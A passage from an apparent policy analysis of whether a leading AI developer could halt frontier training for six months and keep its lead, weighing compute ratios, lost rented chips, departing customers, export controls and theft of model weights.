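It can use them to get ahead again. At the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use, better algorithms make each operation go 2.8 times as far every year, or about 1.7 times in six months. If the rival keeps all its new methods secret and the leader has found none of its own, the leader's fivefold advantage is worth only a threefold one. Effective compute grows 14-fold per year, so the leader's next full-sized model would be ahead by

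ln 3 / ln 14 ≈ 0.42 years,

or five months. Training that model would take some months, and the leader would have to judge that it was now safe to build.

The outcome is much worse if something goes wrong during the halt:

| What happens | Models after six months | Leader's chips compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Income holds | Level | 5 times |
| Leader can afford only half its planned new chips | Level | 3.9 times |
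| Landlord takes back 30% of the fleet and rents it to others | Level | 3.5 times |
| Landlord rents that 30% to the rival | Level | 1.4 times |
| Thieves give the rival the leader's weights on the first day | Rival up to six months ahead | 5 times |

**Customers leave.** Extra serving capacity is worth little once customers prefer a newer model. They may start to leave before the rival catches up, because other companies also release models. The leader would then have less income but still owe money for chips it had already ordered. If the customers went to the rival, the rival could buy more chips, and the ratio would fall below 3.9. The leader might keep more customers by making its existing model cheaper to run, without building a more capable one.

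**A leader could lose rented chips during a halt.** Some of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX allow either side to leave with 90 days' notice, which is shorter than a six-month halt. Who rents the chips next matters more than the loss itself. If the rival does, it gains what the leader loses, and a fivefold lead nearly disappears. A leader planning a halt would therefore want to own its chips or have leases that outlast the halt.

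**The rival is in another country.** An American leader could ask its own government to hold domestic rivals to the same limits, and Amodei's plan puts this before agreement with China. A foreign rival would be free to continue. But export controls could stop it from renting the chips the leader loses, which would remove the worst case for rented capacity. They might also lengthen the head start. Anthropic argues in its paper on 2028 that the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened chip controls and stopped distillation. A leader 18 months ahead could stop for six months and still be a year ahead, but most current estimates of the gap are much shorter than 18 months.

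**Thieves take the weights.** The rival is now even with the leader when the halt begins, instead of six months behind. If it keeps its usual pace, it ends the halt six months ahead, and it might go faster by using the stolen model for research. The leader can still run five times as many copies of its own model, but the rival's model is now better. When the leader learned of the theft, perhaps months later, it would have to decide immediately whether to abandon the halt. A leader that intends to halt therefore needs strong security beforehand.

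The rival may also need very few of its chips to build something dangerous. Even a training run 100 times as large as DeepSeek-R1's would occupy less than a tenth of the rival's starting fleet for 90 days. By the end, the rival has about as many chips as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The leader's larger fleet would not prevent such a run, but it could help the leader find and fix weaknesses that the rival's system might exploit. The leader's safety research could also make that system less dangerous if the rival adopted it. A rival that refused to slow down might not bother, especially if the safer method took longer or made its model less useful.
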